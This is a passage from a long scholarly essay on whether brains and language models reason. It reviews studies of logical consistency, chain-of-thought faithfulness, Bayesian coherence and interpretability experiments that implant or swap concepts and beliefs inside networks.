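All of these experiments test whether a subject reaches the right conclusion, which is closer to testing truth-preservation than coherence. To test coherence, researchers have compared brain activity when the subject is and isn't looking at something.

The comparison relies on the sampling hypothesis. *How the Brain Might Work* (Pitkow and Angelaki, 2017) describes this as the theory that cortical activity at any moment represents one interpretation of the scene, and that how often each interpretation occurs over time reflects its probability. Hinton and Sejnowski's network works this way.

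In the town with more cleaning lorries, its rain unit is on 43% of the time on wet mornings, which make up 42% of the total, and 3% of the time on dry ones. That averages about 20%, which is also how often the unit is on when the network runs freely with no evidence. This isn't a coincidence. If a system's model is right about the world and it updates by Bayes's rule, its conclusions, averaged over everything it observes, must equal its prior:

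prior probability of a cause = sum over observations of (probability of the observation × probability of the cause given that observation)

If spontaneous activity in the cortex reflects the brain's prior, it should match the average activity that natural scenes evoke. Berkes and colleagues reported in 2011 that the two became more alike in the visual cortex of ferrets as the animals grew up, and that this was specific to natural scenes. There is no reason to expect such a match in an untrained network, so the change with age suggests that experience or maturation fitted the cortex to its surroundings.

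The match is still a fairly easy test to pass. A system that ignored its input and kept the rain unit on 20% of the time would match perfectly. So would one that recorded its past responses and replayed them at random in the dark. Ordinary wiring could also produce some likeness between the two kinds of activity, even if neither represents probabilities, because the same connections make the same cells fire together whether or not there is anything to see.

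The example of the system that ignores its input suggests a further test. The experimenter could change how often something occurs, then check both that spontaneous activity moves to the new frequency and that the response to each piece of evidence changes by the amount Bayes's rule requires. Pitkow and Angelaki also recommend more natural and more complex tasks, because simple transformations of the sensory input can solve many standard tasks. For example, the learner can put B ahead of D by adding and subtracting scores.

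## Do language models draw valid conclusions and hold coherent beliefs?

Even without controlling what a language model has learned, a tester can write problems that have the same logic as familiar ones but a different subject, length or wording. If the model draws its answers from the premises, these changes shouldn't affect its accuracy much.

### High marks for the wrong method

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on puzzles made of facts and rules. For example, given that Alice is smart and that if she is smart she is evil, the model has to determine whether she is evil. They generated the puzzles in two ways. In the rule-first method, a program picked facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. In the label-first method, the program chose which adjectives were true of Alice,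 then wrote facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any puzzle in the set, and the same rules of logic apply to both.

After training on rule-first puzzles, BERT got at least 95.5% of new ones right at every length up to six steps. On six-step label-first puzzles it got 57.3% right, little better than chance. Training on both kinds didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the label-first method, accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%.

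BERT had learned statistical features of the puzzles, such as the number of rules. An extra rule can add conclusions but cannot remove any, so a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have the answer "yes". In rule-first puzzles with more than 40 rules, most answers were "yes". Zhang and colleagues could balance out this feature, but they argue that there are countless others.

Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer applied every rule whose conditions it had already proved, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. The same architecture can therefore either work out its answers or merely track statistics, and a high score on a familiar kind of puzzle doesn't show which it is doing. These results come from a small network trained on a single task, so they are a reason to test current models carefully but don't show what those models can't do.

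### The same logic in other words

Current models do far better when they can write out their reasoning. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 puzzles about people standing in a line. The model read sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in shuffled order and had to say whether the person at one end stood in front of the person at the other. A second version of each puzzle had the same logic but used sentences like "Bob is behind Amy".

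On puzzles with 4 to 1,024 people in the line, GPT-5.4 solved 77.1% of the original versions and 82.6% of the reworded ones without written reasoning, and 99.9% and 99.4% at its high reasoning setting. With 2,048 people, it solved 94.0% of the original versions but only 65.0% of the reworded ones at the high setting. Jiang and Zhai also changed the mix of wordings at that length, so the extra people may not be the only cause of the drop. A model could also lose track of one sentence among two thousand, which isn't a failure of logic.

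The successes don't show that GPT-5.4 linked a thousand premises together, because the puzzles allow a shortcut that Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. If Amy is at the front, only one sentence mentions her, and it puts her in front of somebody. A model that finds this sentence can answer "yes" and ignore the rest. Asking about people in the middle of the line would be a better test, because the shortcut can fail there. Suppose the order is Amy, Bob, Carl, Dan. A model that used the shortcut to decide whether Carl is in front of Bob might find "Carl is in front of Dan" and wrongly answer "yes". Experimenters test pigeons on B and D instead of A and E for the same reason.

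The results for the longest lines also show that consistency can be misleading. At the low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to the two versions of a puzzle 82.5% of the time, versus 67.0% at the high setting. But its accuracy at the low setting was only 64.5% on the original wording and 53.0% on the other. Jiang and Zhai's correction for chance implies that it gave the same one of the two possible answers about nine times in ten, and a model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly consistent regardless of its accuracy.

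Accuracy can also hide inconsistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 350 families of questions, each containing an original question and several logically related versions of it. One change is contraposition, which turns "if it rains, the street is wet" into "if the street is not wet, it is not raining".

| Model | Original questions right | Consistent across the family | Consistent under contraposition |
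|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 are equally accurate on the original questions, but the smaller model contradicts itself much more often. Reasoning removes most of that gap, but it also lowers both models' accuracy on the originals somewhat. Choosing by the first column alone would lead to the wrong model for any job that involves rewording.

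### When the conclusion is hard to believe

"All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, which psychologists call a content effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several studies that found the same tendency in language models.

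The size of the content effect varies widely between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that 14 models did about 11 percentage points better on average when logic and common sense agreed. The difference was under 2 points for the best models and nearly 47 for the worst, so the best models may show less of the effect than many people do.

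Small effects are hard to measure, however. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms, split equally between valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The organisers ranked systems by this formula:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

With the content effect measured in percentage points, a system with 99% accuracy and a 1-point effect scores about 58, while a system with 90% accuracy and no effect scores 90. Yet in a group of 240 syllogisms, a 1-point difference is two or three answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, criticises the formula for this sensitivity and warns that the data may not separate a real content effect from noise.

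Subject matter can also affect longer deductions. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,880 generated problems with chains of 5 to 20 steps, which a language model had worded in English as problems about food, animals, university or mathematics. Accuracy varied with the topic even when the logical structure was the same, and it fell with longer chains or more irrelevant rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, was less affected than most by irrelevant rules.

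Zheng and colleagues checked each English version by translating it back into logic and confirming that the right answer hadn't changed. A clumsy sentence could pass this check, so some of the differences between topics may come from the writing. Even so, wording and topic probably make some difference to a system that learned its logic from texts about particular things.

Puzzles with invented words test this more directly. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode off, ordering puzzles that used made-up comparative words, and it got 87.1% right. When puzzles were reworded with made-up words for directions, accuracy was 54.6%, even when the prompt explained which words were opposites. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's formal rules should apply equally to both kinds of puzzle. A model that could spell out its reasoning might do better, so these results apply only to this model's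 immediate answers.

### What the written steps do

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before it answers. It often looks like an argument, but the model may not have used it as one. To find out, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Google's small open model Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of alteration wasn't the main reason for the difference, because when only numbers were altered, the rate still rose from 3.9% on the school problems to 64.5% on harder arithmetic.

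Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps are mostly decorative on easy tasks and matter more on hard ones. The second claim is well supported, but the first is less certain. A pupil who finds "7 + 5 = 13" halfway through her homework may carry on with 12. Her written steps didn't determine her answer, but it would be odd to call them decorative. Jia and Mu used another language model to judge whether an error had been ignored or corrected. The share of continuations judged to have silently ignored the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions, so only the share of wrong answers is a firm result.

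Recovering from an error can be a sign of inference. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) includes a problem in which putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N makes a number that is 12 less than nine times N. So 500 + N = 9N − 12, and N is 64. The researchers inserted a false "fact" into the model's reasoning, that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. This contradicts the problem, in which nine times N is 12 more than the number with a 5 in front. A model that notices the conflict and drops the false statement has made its premises more coherent and kept its answer true.

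von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models on 600 mathematics problems that all of them could solve, and the models usually recovered from this kind of interference. Rewriting the reasoning in other words, without changing its content, lowered accuracy. The rewritten versions had fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", which often come just before a model corrects itself. So the models coped with many false statements but did worse after a change that preserved truth. Their reasoning depends partly on the style of the text, and a test that considers only its logic would miss this.

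The position of the answer can also distort these experiments. Many mathematics datasets end each solution with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, altered the final third of such solutions before giving them to Qwen 2.5-3B. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 when he removed the answer line, so the small model had mainly been copying the stated answer. When a correct solution ended with a wrong answer, models with 7 billion parameters nearly always gave the wrong answer, while one with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time. Garcia's paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, but removing the answer line is a simple control that other experiments should include.

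Models may also keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated after each step how likely a model was to give each answer. An answer's probability often jumped in a single step and then stayed at its new level while the model wrote more. The researchers could cut up to 55% of the text with little effect on accuracy. Steps after the jump may still be useful checks, since a check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged.

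### Somebody else's maze

Reasoning text can help a network even when the text is unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some learned only from mazes and their correct paths. Others also learned from records of how a standard search program had explored each maze. A third group learned from the same data with the records shuffled, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

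On mazes like those in training, the networks trained only on paths solved 10.0%, those trained with the right records solved 79.9%, and those trained with the wrong records solved 83.3%. The wrong records had a larger advantage on another set of mazes, where networks trained with them solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained with the right records. None of the records written by the networks trained with the wrong records was a valid search of the maze they were given.

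This is strong evidence that intermediate text can be useful without being a chain of premises. Writing in a regular format may simply give a network more computation before it has to choose a path. In support of this, consistency in the training records seems to have mattered more than relevance. Accuracy was lower when a few records were shuffled than when none were, but it recovered when most or all were shuffled.

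Valmeekam and colleagues then rewarded the networks for correct paths. Among those trained on the right records, accuracy on the second set of mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Rewarding right answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning improves.

*Position* (2025) argues against describing such text as thinking and also objects to people treating its length as a measure of effort. In the maze experiments, length had almost no correlation with maze difficulty across all the tests, though the correlation was moderate (0.40) on mazes of the kind used in training.

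Generalising from these networks to every language model would be a mistake, because they had never learned what any of the text meant and nothing in the shuffled training data gave them a reason to use it. When steps in its reasoning were altered, Gemma, which had learned from ordinary text, followed them to wrong answers on 41% of the harder tasks, so the content of its reasoning clearly affected its answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, by inserting hints into their reasoning.

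### Proofs that a machine has checked

In mathematics, a program can check the written steps. The checker for Lean, a language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

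A proof that Lean accepts is about the best evidence of truth-preservation available. The main risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant, so a person still has to read the definitions. For example, if someone defines prime numbers in a way that accidentally leaves out 2, Lean will accept a proof that every prime is odd.

However, the certificate for the text doesn't show that the process that produced it meets Kiefer's mark. Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs and the checker accepts one. Model and checker together have a strong tendency to preserve truth, but the model alone has a weak one, since its other 999 attempts failed. To judge the model, we would need to know how many of its attempts failed and how they went wrong.

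A model that finds interesting proofs in a reasonable time must have a good way of choosing what to try, even if a checker discards its failed attempts. Typing symbols at random would in principle also produce valid proofs, but there are about 10^170 ways to type 100 characters from a set of 50, and interesting proofs are usually longer than that. If the theorem is new, the model also can't have copied its proof from stored answers. New proofs are therefore good evidence that a model can extend what it has learned to new cases. They don't show whether it chooses each step by applying rules, by following learned statistics about which steps tend to work, or by some mixture of the two, as human mathematicians probably do.

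### Do the probabilities fit together?

Coherence is easier to test when a model gives probabilities. Whatever A and B are, coherent probabilities must satisfy these identities:

- p(not A) = 1 − p(A)
- p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)
- p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)
- p(B) = p(A) × p(B given A) + p(not A) × p(B given not A)

A tester can ask for each probability in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. Suppose the model gives rain a probability of 20%, and wet streets a probability of 90% if it rains and 15% if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, it should give wet streets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%. If it gives 45%, its answers are incoherent, although each might sound sensible and we can't tell which is wrong. This test uses the probabilities in the model's own answers, whereas in contrast-consistent search, researchers looked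 for a direction in the model's activations that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities summing to 1.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares how models change their probabilities after reading evidence with the changes Bayes's rule requires. In five model families trained only to predict text, larger and more capable models came closer to the rule.

Larger models may be more coherent simply because they track statistics more accurately, rather than because they reason better. Frequencies always satisfy the identities of probability theory. Counts of rainy and wet mornings in any town, for example, fit together whatever the weather has been. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its data exactly would therefore be coherent without ever adjusting one probability to fit another. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could invent a town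 with unusual weather and see whether the model's answers still fit together.

### Forecasting the next forecast

Coherence also limits how forecasts can change over time. On average, tomorrow's forecast of an event should equal today's forecast of the same event. If you expect to become more confident of rain, you should already be more confident now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

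The comparison of spontaneous and evoked activity in the cortex relied on the same rule, that Bayesian posteriors must average out to the prior. A forecast may change a lot, but nobody can predict that it will rise on average.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a version of this test in which a model generates its own evidence. If a coin has landed heads 6 times in 10, someone who began with no opinion about its bias should give heads a probability of 7/12, or 58.3%, on the next toss. If she then makes up the result of that toss using this probability, her forecast of heads on the following toss should be 8/13 (61.5%) after imaginary heads and 7/13 (53.8%) after imaginary tails. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how likely she was to imagine each result, is still 58.3%, because she has learned nothing about the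 coin by imagining a toss.

A model that said 70% after generating heads and 54% after generating tails would average about 63%, so its confidence would have risen without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. They reported that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated, in some settings, the condition that a model's own generated data shouldn't change its forecast on average. The forecasts met the condition over short runs of generated data but drifted over longer ones. They concluded that these models don't learn from the examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way.

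A model that drifts still obeys the probability axioms, because any model that generates one item at a time, each with a probability that depends on the items before it, automatically defines coherent probabilities for whole sequences. Drift shows that the model's probabilities depend on the order of the data, which Falck and colleagues' test doesn't allow. In ordinary text, order nearly always matters, so expecting trends and streaks is sensible. But if the prompt makes clear that the tosses are independent, that premise rules out trends, and a model that drifts has failed to use it.

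The models in that study are now old, and later work has changed the method. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) points out that researchers who see only a model's samples can't easily distinguish a change in its forecast from an effect of sampling. It instead applies the martingale condition directly to the model's predicted probabilities.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the condition to test written reasoning by comparing a model's probability before reasoning with the change that follows. If the initial probability doesn't predict the direction of the change, the slope of the line relating them is zero. If a model tends to move from 70% to 80% and from 30% to 20%, the slope is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. The model is reinforcing whatever opinion it started with, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

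A slope of zero is weak evidence of good reasoning, since a model that never changed its answer would also score zero. Random variation in the first answer can hide entrenchment. If a model that usually answers 60% happens to give 70%, its next answer will probably be lower, which lowers the slope. A tester could reduce this effect by asking for the first probability several times and averaging the answers.

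### The argument that language models don't reason

Højer has a more general objection, which applies however few mistakes a model makes. Reasoning is usually defined as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes a limited stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training makes these probabilities match the data. When a model writes a chain of thought, it only applies the same function again to a longer text. Højer argues that nothing in this procedure enforces logic, so whatever looks like logic is a regularity copied from the data.

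Højer suggests measuring how closely a model approximates logic. Suppose that after "It is raining. If it rains, the streets get wet. The streets are", a model assigns a probability of 95% to "wet" and 5% to "dry". After a logically equivalent rewording, it assigns 80% and 20%. The two distributions differ by 15 percentage points, which measures how sensitive the model is to wording. Modus ponens requires "wet", so the model falls short of it by 5 points with the first wording and 20 with the second. A perfectly logical system would score zero on both measures.

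These are good measures, and the tests with reworded puzzles estimate something similar. The argument that language models don't reason because they are Markov kernels is much weaker, since being a Markov kernel doesn't prevent a system from reasoning. The version of BERT that Zhang and colleagues built by hand is also a Markov kernel, because it takes in text and gives out probabilities, yet it goes from facts to conclusions by applying one rule after another.

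Højer's description leaves out how the function computes its answers. A lookup table covering every possible text would be far too big to store, so a model has to calculate its probabilities, and some ways of calculating them could be inferences. The training goal doesn't determine whether a model makes inferences. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, whether or not they were logical, and it still produced people who can follow a proof.

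Højer could reply that a hand-built network shows only what is possible, while ordinary training on the same puzzles produced a network that relied on statistics. This is fair, but it makes the argument an empirical one about what training produces in a particular model, and the evidence on that has changed a good deal since BERT. Requiring a guarantee of logical consistency is also too strict, because people have no such guarantee and are influenced by wording and by what they already believe.

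His point about outputs holds despite these objections. He accepts that even very good scores on his measures would show only that a model's answers are stable. A network could get such scores by applying general rules or by combining thousands of statistical features that rarely produce errors.

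## What can be learned by changing a network's internal states?

Suppose two networks both output "drive slowly" when given the input "it is raining". One first forms an intermediate state, "the roads are wet", and the other links rain directly to slow driving. We can't tell them apart from these outputs, but an engineer can keep the input the same and change the intermediate state to "the roads are dry". If the network then outputs "drive normally", its conclusion depended on the intermediate state.

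Researchers call directly changing a network's internal states an intervention. Telling the network that the roads are dry can't replace an intervention, because that sentence is a new input and may have its own learned link to "drive normally". Interventions can be much more precise in artificial networks than in animals, because an engineer can read and overwrite each of a network's activations, while a neuroscientist can silence a region of a rat's brain.

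With these tools, researchers can check four conditions of rising strength:

- Decodability: an observer can work out the premise from the network's activations.
- Use: the network's output depends on the activations that encode the premise.
- Fit: replacing the premise changes the conclusion in the way the new premise requires.
- Generality: the same mechanism works for unrelated contents.

Decodability is weak evidence of inference because a network can contain information without using it. In the network with the direct link, an observer who finds "it is raining" can work out that the roads are wet, even if the network never does. Use is stronger evidence, but an intervention can change the output merely by damaging the network, just as cutting a wire stops a radio from playing a tune that wasn't stored in the wire. Fit makes damage an unlikely explanation, since random damage is very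 unlikely to produce "don't drive" just when the engineer replaces "wet" with "icy". A network could still pass these tests with a circuit that handles only roads and weather, so generality matters too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference requires something like generality, but Kiefer's doesn't.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

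Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more readable copy of the model with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to form a hypothesis about the steps the model takes, then tested that hypothesis by changing the original model's internal states. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

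"Sacramento" is the wrong answer to the question, but it would be right if Dallas were in California. The step from state to capital therefore preserves truth in a merely possible case, as Kiefer's mark requires.

The model outputs "Austin" because "Texas" and "capital" act together. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, it output something else. A sceptic might attribute the answer to a chain of associations from Dallas to Texas to Austin, like a rat's from a tone to a light to food, but that wouldn't explain why the model outputs "Austin", since Texas should also be associated with Houston and cowboys. The last step is still recall, as it would be for a person, because nobody can deduce the capital of Texas. As with the child who adds in columns, the question is whether the model can combine stored facts in ways it hasn't stored.

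The evidence for this one sentence is good, but Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route. They report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. The example therefore shows that a language model can work this way, but not how often it does.

### One swap, several questions

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran similar swaps on a larger scale. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later. This gave them a direction for each concept, which they used to replace one concept with another.

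When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered "8". After researchers replaced its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions, swaps of this kind produced the required answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps probably don't work just by inserting an answer already present in the concept's direction, such as a little of "8" in "spider", because swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers themselves.

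The researchers tested whether the same swap works across different questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps ranked the required answer first, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. A 40% success rate is far above chance, because the answer had to outrank every other word in the vocabulary, but it is well below what a fully general mechanism would produce. Failures were most common where the original concept had been only weakly present along the direction the researchers found. The researchers may have missed the model's real representation, so a failed swap is weak evidence that the model isn't inferring.

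A model that stored capitals, languages and continents in separate lists could also pass the France test. The test shows that many processes can use the same premise, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require a single rule that applies to many premises.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model doesn't always use information that can be decoded from its activations. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally easy to decode from the activations in each task, but the model used it in only some of them. Whether a state serves as a premise can therefore depend on the task.

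### A rule for climbing trees

The best evidence for a rule that applies regardless of subject matter comes from a much smaller network. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to find paths through trees. Each tree is a set of numbered points joined by one-way links that branch out from a root. The network reads the links in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and has to write the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 points each, it found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

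Suppose the root is 4, the goal is 5, and the links include 4→7, 7→9 and 9→5. The network's first layer stores, with each point, the point that leads to it. The next layer finds the link that ends at 5 and copies its starting point, 9. The following layers do the same for 9 and then 7, which brings the search back to 4. The first step from the root must therefore be to 7.

Each layer follows the rule "find the link that ends here and go to where it starts", whatever the numbers are. This rule is close to the formal rules that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, and the network learned it from examples. Højer's argument that next-word predictors only copy regularities from data doesn't allow for learning such a rule, unless a general rule counts as a regularity.

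Brinkmann and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing part of a layer's output with the output that part gave for a different tree. The two trees had the same point at the relevant height above the goal. If that part of the layer represents only this point, the replacement should make no difference, and on paths of up to five steps it made almost none. This test kept the content fixed and changed nearly everything else, unlike the California swap, which changed the content to see whether the answer would change.

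The network has six layers and uses the first to attach the links, so it can climb only five steps this way. For longer paths, it runs several backward searches at once and joins them up. If that isn't enough, it guesses by checking which of the next points are dead ends. So one network can follow a valid rule on paths within its reach and a rough shortcut on longer ones, and a score averaged over all trees would hide the difference. Writing down intermediate steps can remove the limit. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that climbs a tree by writing one point at a time and reading each one back.

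### Predicting digits, representing causes

In these experiments, the premises are facts the network has learned or read. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for conclusions about something the network never sees. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a process with hidden states.

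One of their illustrations is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats. Someone who starts watching partway through gives each position in the cycle a probability of one third. If she sees 0 and then 1, she can be certain that the coin toss is next. If she sees 1 and then 0, she can use Bayes's rule to work out that the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

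In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case but has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. An observer who remembered only her prediction for the next digit couldn't tell the two cases apart, so she would predict later digits less well. To keep predicting well, she has to track the probability she assigns to each possible hidden position. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state.

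In one experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a network on sequences from a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. An ideal observer's beliefs, plotted this way, form a fractal. The researchers fitted a probe, which calculates weighted sums of the network's activations, to recover these beliefs. The probe's outputs formed the same fractal, which became clearer as training went on. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences and fitted the probe again, the pattern collapsed.

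In another process, two coin tosses are followed by a digit that records whether they differ, and many different beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-digit predictions accounted for 31%. This comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because the researchers had found the representations by fitting them to beliefs.

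These results make it hard to treat inference and statistical tracking as alternatives. The network was trained only to predict, yet its activations came to encode what a Bayesian observer would conclude about a hidden cause.

A sceptic could describe the same activations as an efficient summary of the past, without referring to causes. Shai and colleagues accept that infinitely many hidden mechanisms could produce the same sequences, so the real one can't be identified from the sequences alone. But people who infer hidden causes from observations often can't rule out the alternatives either. The more serious gap is that Shai and colleagues only decoded the beliefs, and they say they didn't test whether the network uses them for Bayesian updating.

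### Readable but idle

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the three-state network trained by Shai and colleagues uses the beliefs that probes read from it. They fitted several probes to the network, used each one to implant a different belief, and checked whether the network's predictions changed as that belief implied. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

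| How they chose the directions | Decoding error | Error after implanting a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Best decoding, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Best decoding, with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Best results from interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe that read the beliefs most accurately was useless for changing them, and moving the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. The formula for a probe's weights explains why this can happen:

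weight on a direction = covariance with the belief ÷ (variance of the direction + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe gives far more weight to the direction in which the activations barely vary. A tiny change along that direction greatly alters the probe's reading but hardly affects the network's output. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

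Testing the probe on new data doesn't reliably reveal the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held back some of the sequences for testing, the idle probe was still about ten times more accurate than the useful one at decoding beliefs. So even nearly perfect decoding is poor evidence that the network uses what the probe decodes.

The success of the other probes is also less informative than it looks. In this three-state process, the belief and the probabilities of the next symbol determine each other, and the researchers intervened at the last stage before the output. Changing the belief there may be the same as changing the prediction directly, so the experiment can't distinguish changing a premise from changing its conclusion.

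### Implanting beliefs in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues mostly used processes in which beliefs contain more information than predictions. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models had to work out each process from the prompt, and a memorised answer was very unlikely to help.

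The models' predictions alone wouldn't show that they tracked the hidden states. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last four letters or so. For a process with three letters, a table with 81 entries could do that. But the researchers could decode an ideal observer's beliefs from the activations of all six models. When they implanted a different belief at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those it implied. When they did this in the later layers, the predictions were about as accurate for the implanted belief as the unaltered model's were for the real sequence. Implanting a random belief didn't have this effect.

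This is good evidence of fit, although Balcells and colleagues point out that every belief still includes a prediction for the next letter, which might explain the result. The machine with the coin toss allows a stricter test. If a model has just processed 1 and then 0, and researchers implant the belief that the coin toss is next, its prediction for the next digit should stay at 50%, but it should now predict with certainty that the digit after that is 0. Balcells and colleagues made changes that didn't affect the current prediction and could still decode them in later layers, but they don't know whether these changes affected later predictions.

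Other experiments support fit. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers replaced a transformer's belief about one of several interacting agents. The altered transformer predicted almost as well from the new belief as an unaltered one did from its own. Partly replacing the belief gave intermediate predictions, as we would expect of inference by degrees. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that implanting a belief about a user's preferences changed a model's recommendations, whereas a random change barely affected them. But the researchers had to alter eight layers at 33 positions in the text, which may mean that the model could reach its answer in other ways.

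When Balcells and colleagues implanted beliefs by intervening in the early layers, later layers often seemed to erase the change and restore the original prediction. This is a failure by the standard of fit, but it might be a success by the standard of coherence, since the implanted belief conflicted with the letters in the prompt and a good reasoner would give it up. Or the later layers may have calculated the belief again from the text, without detecting any conflict. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could compare implanted beliefs that agree with the rest of the prompt with ones that don't. A network that increases coherence should keep more of the beliefs that agree, while one that recalculates everything should erase both kinds equally.

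### When does a representation count as a belief?

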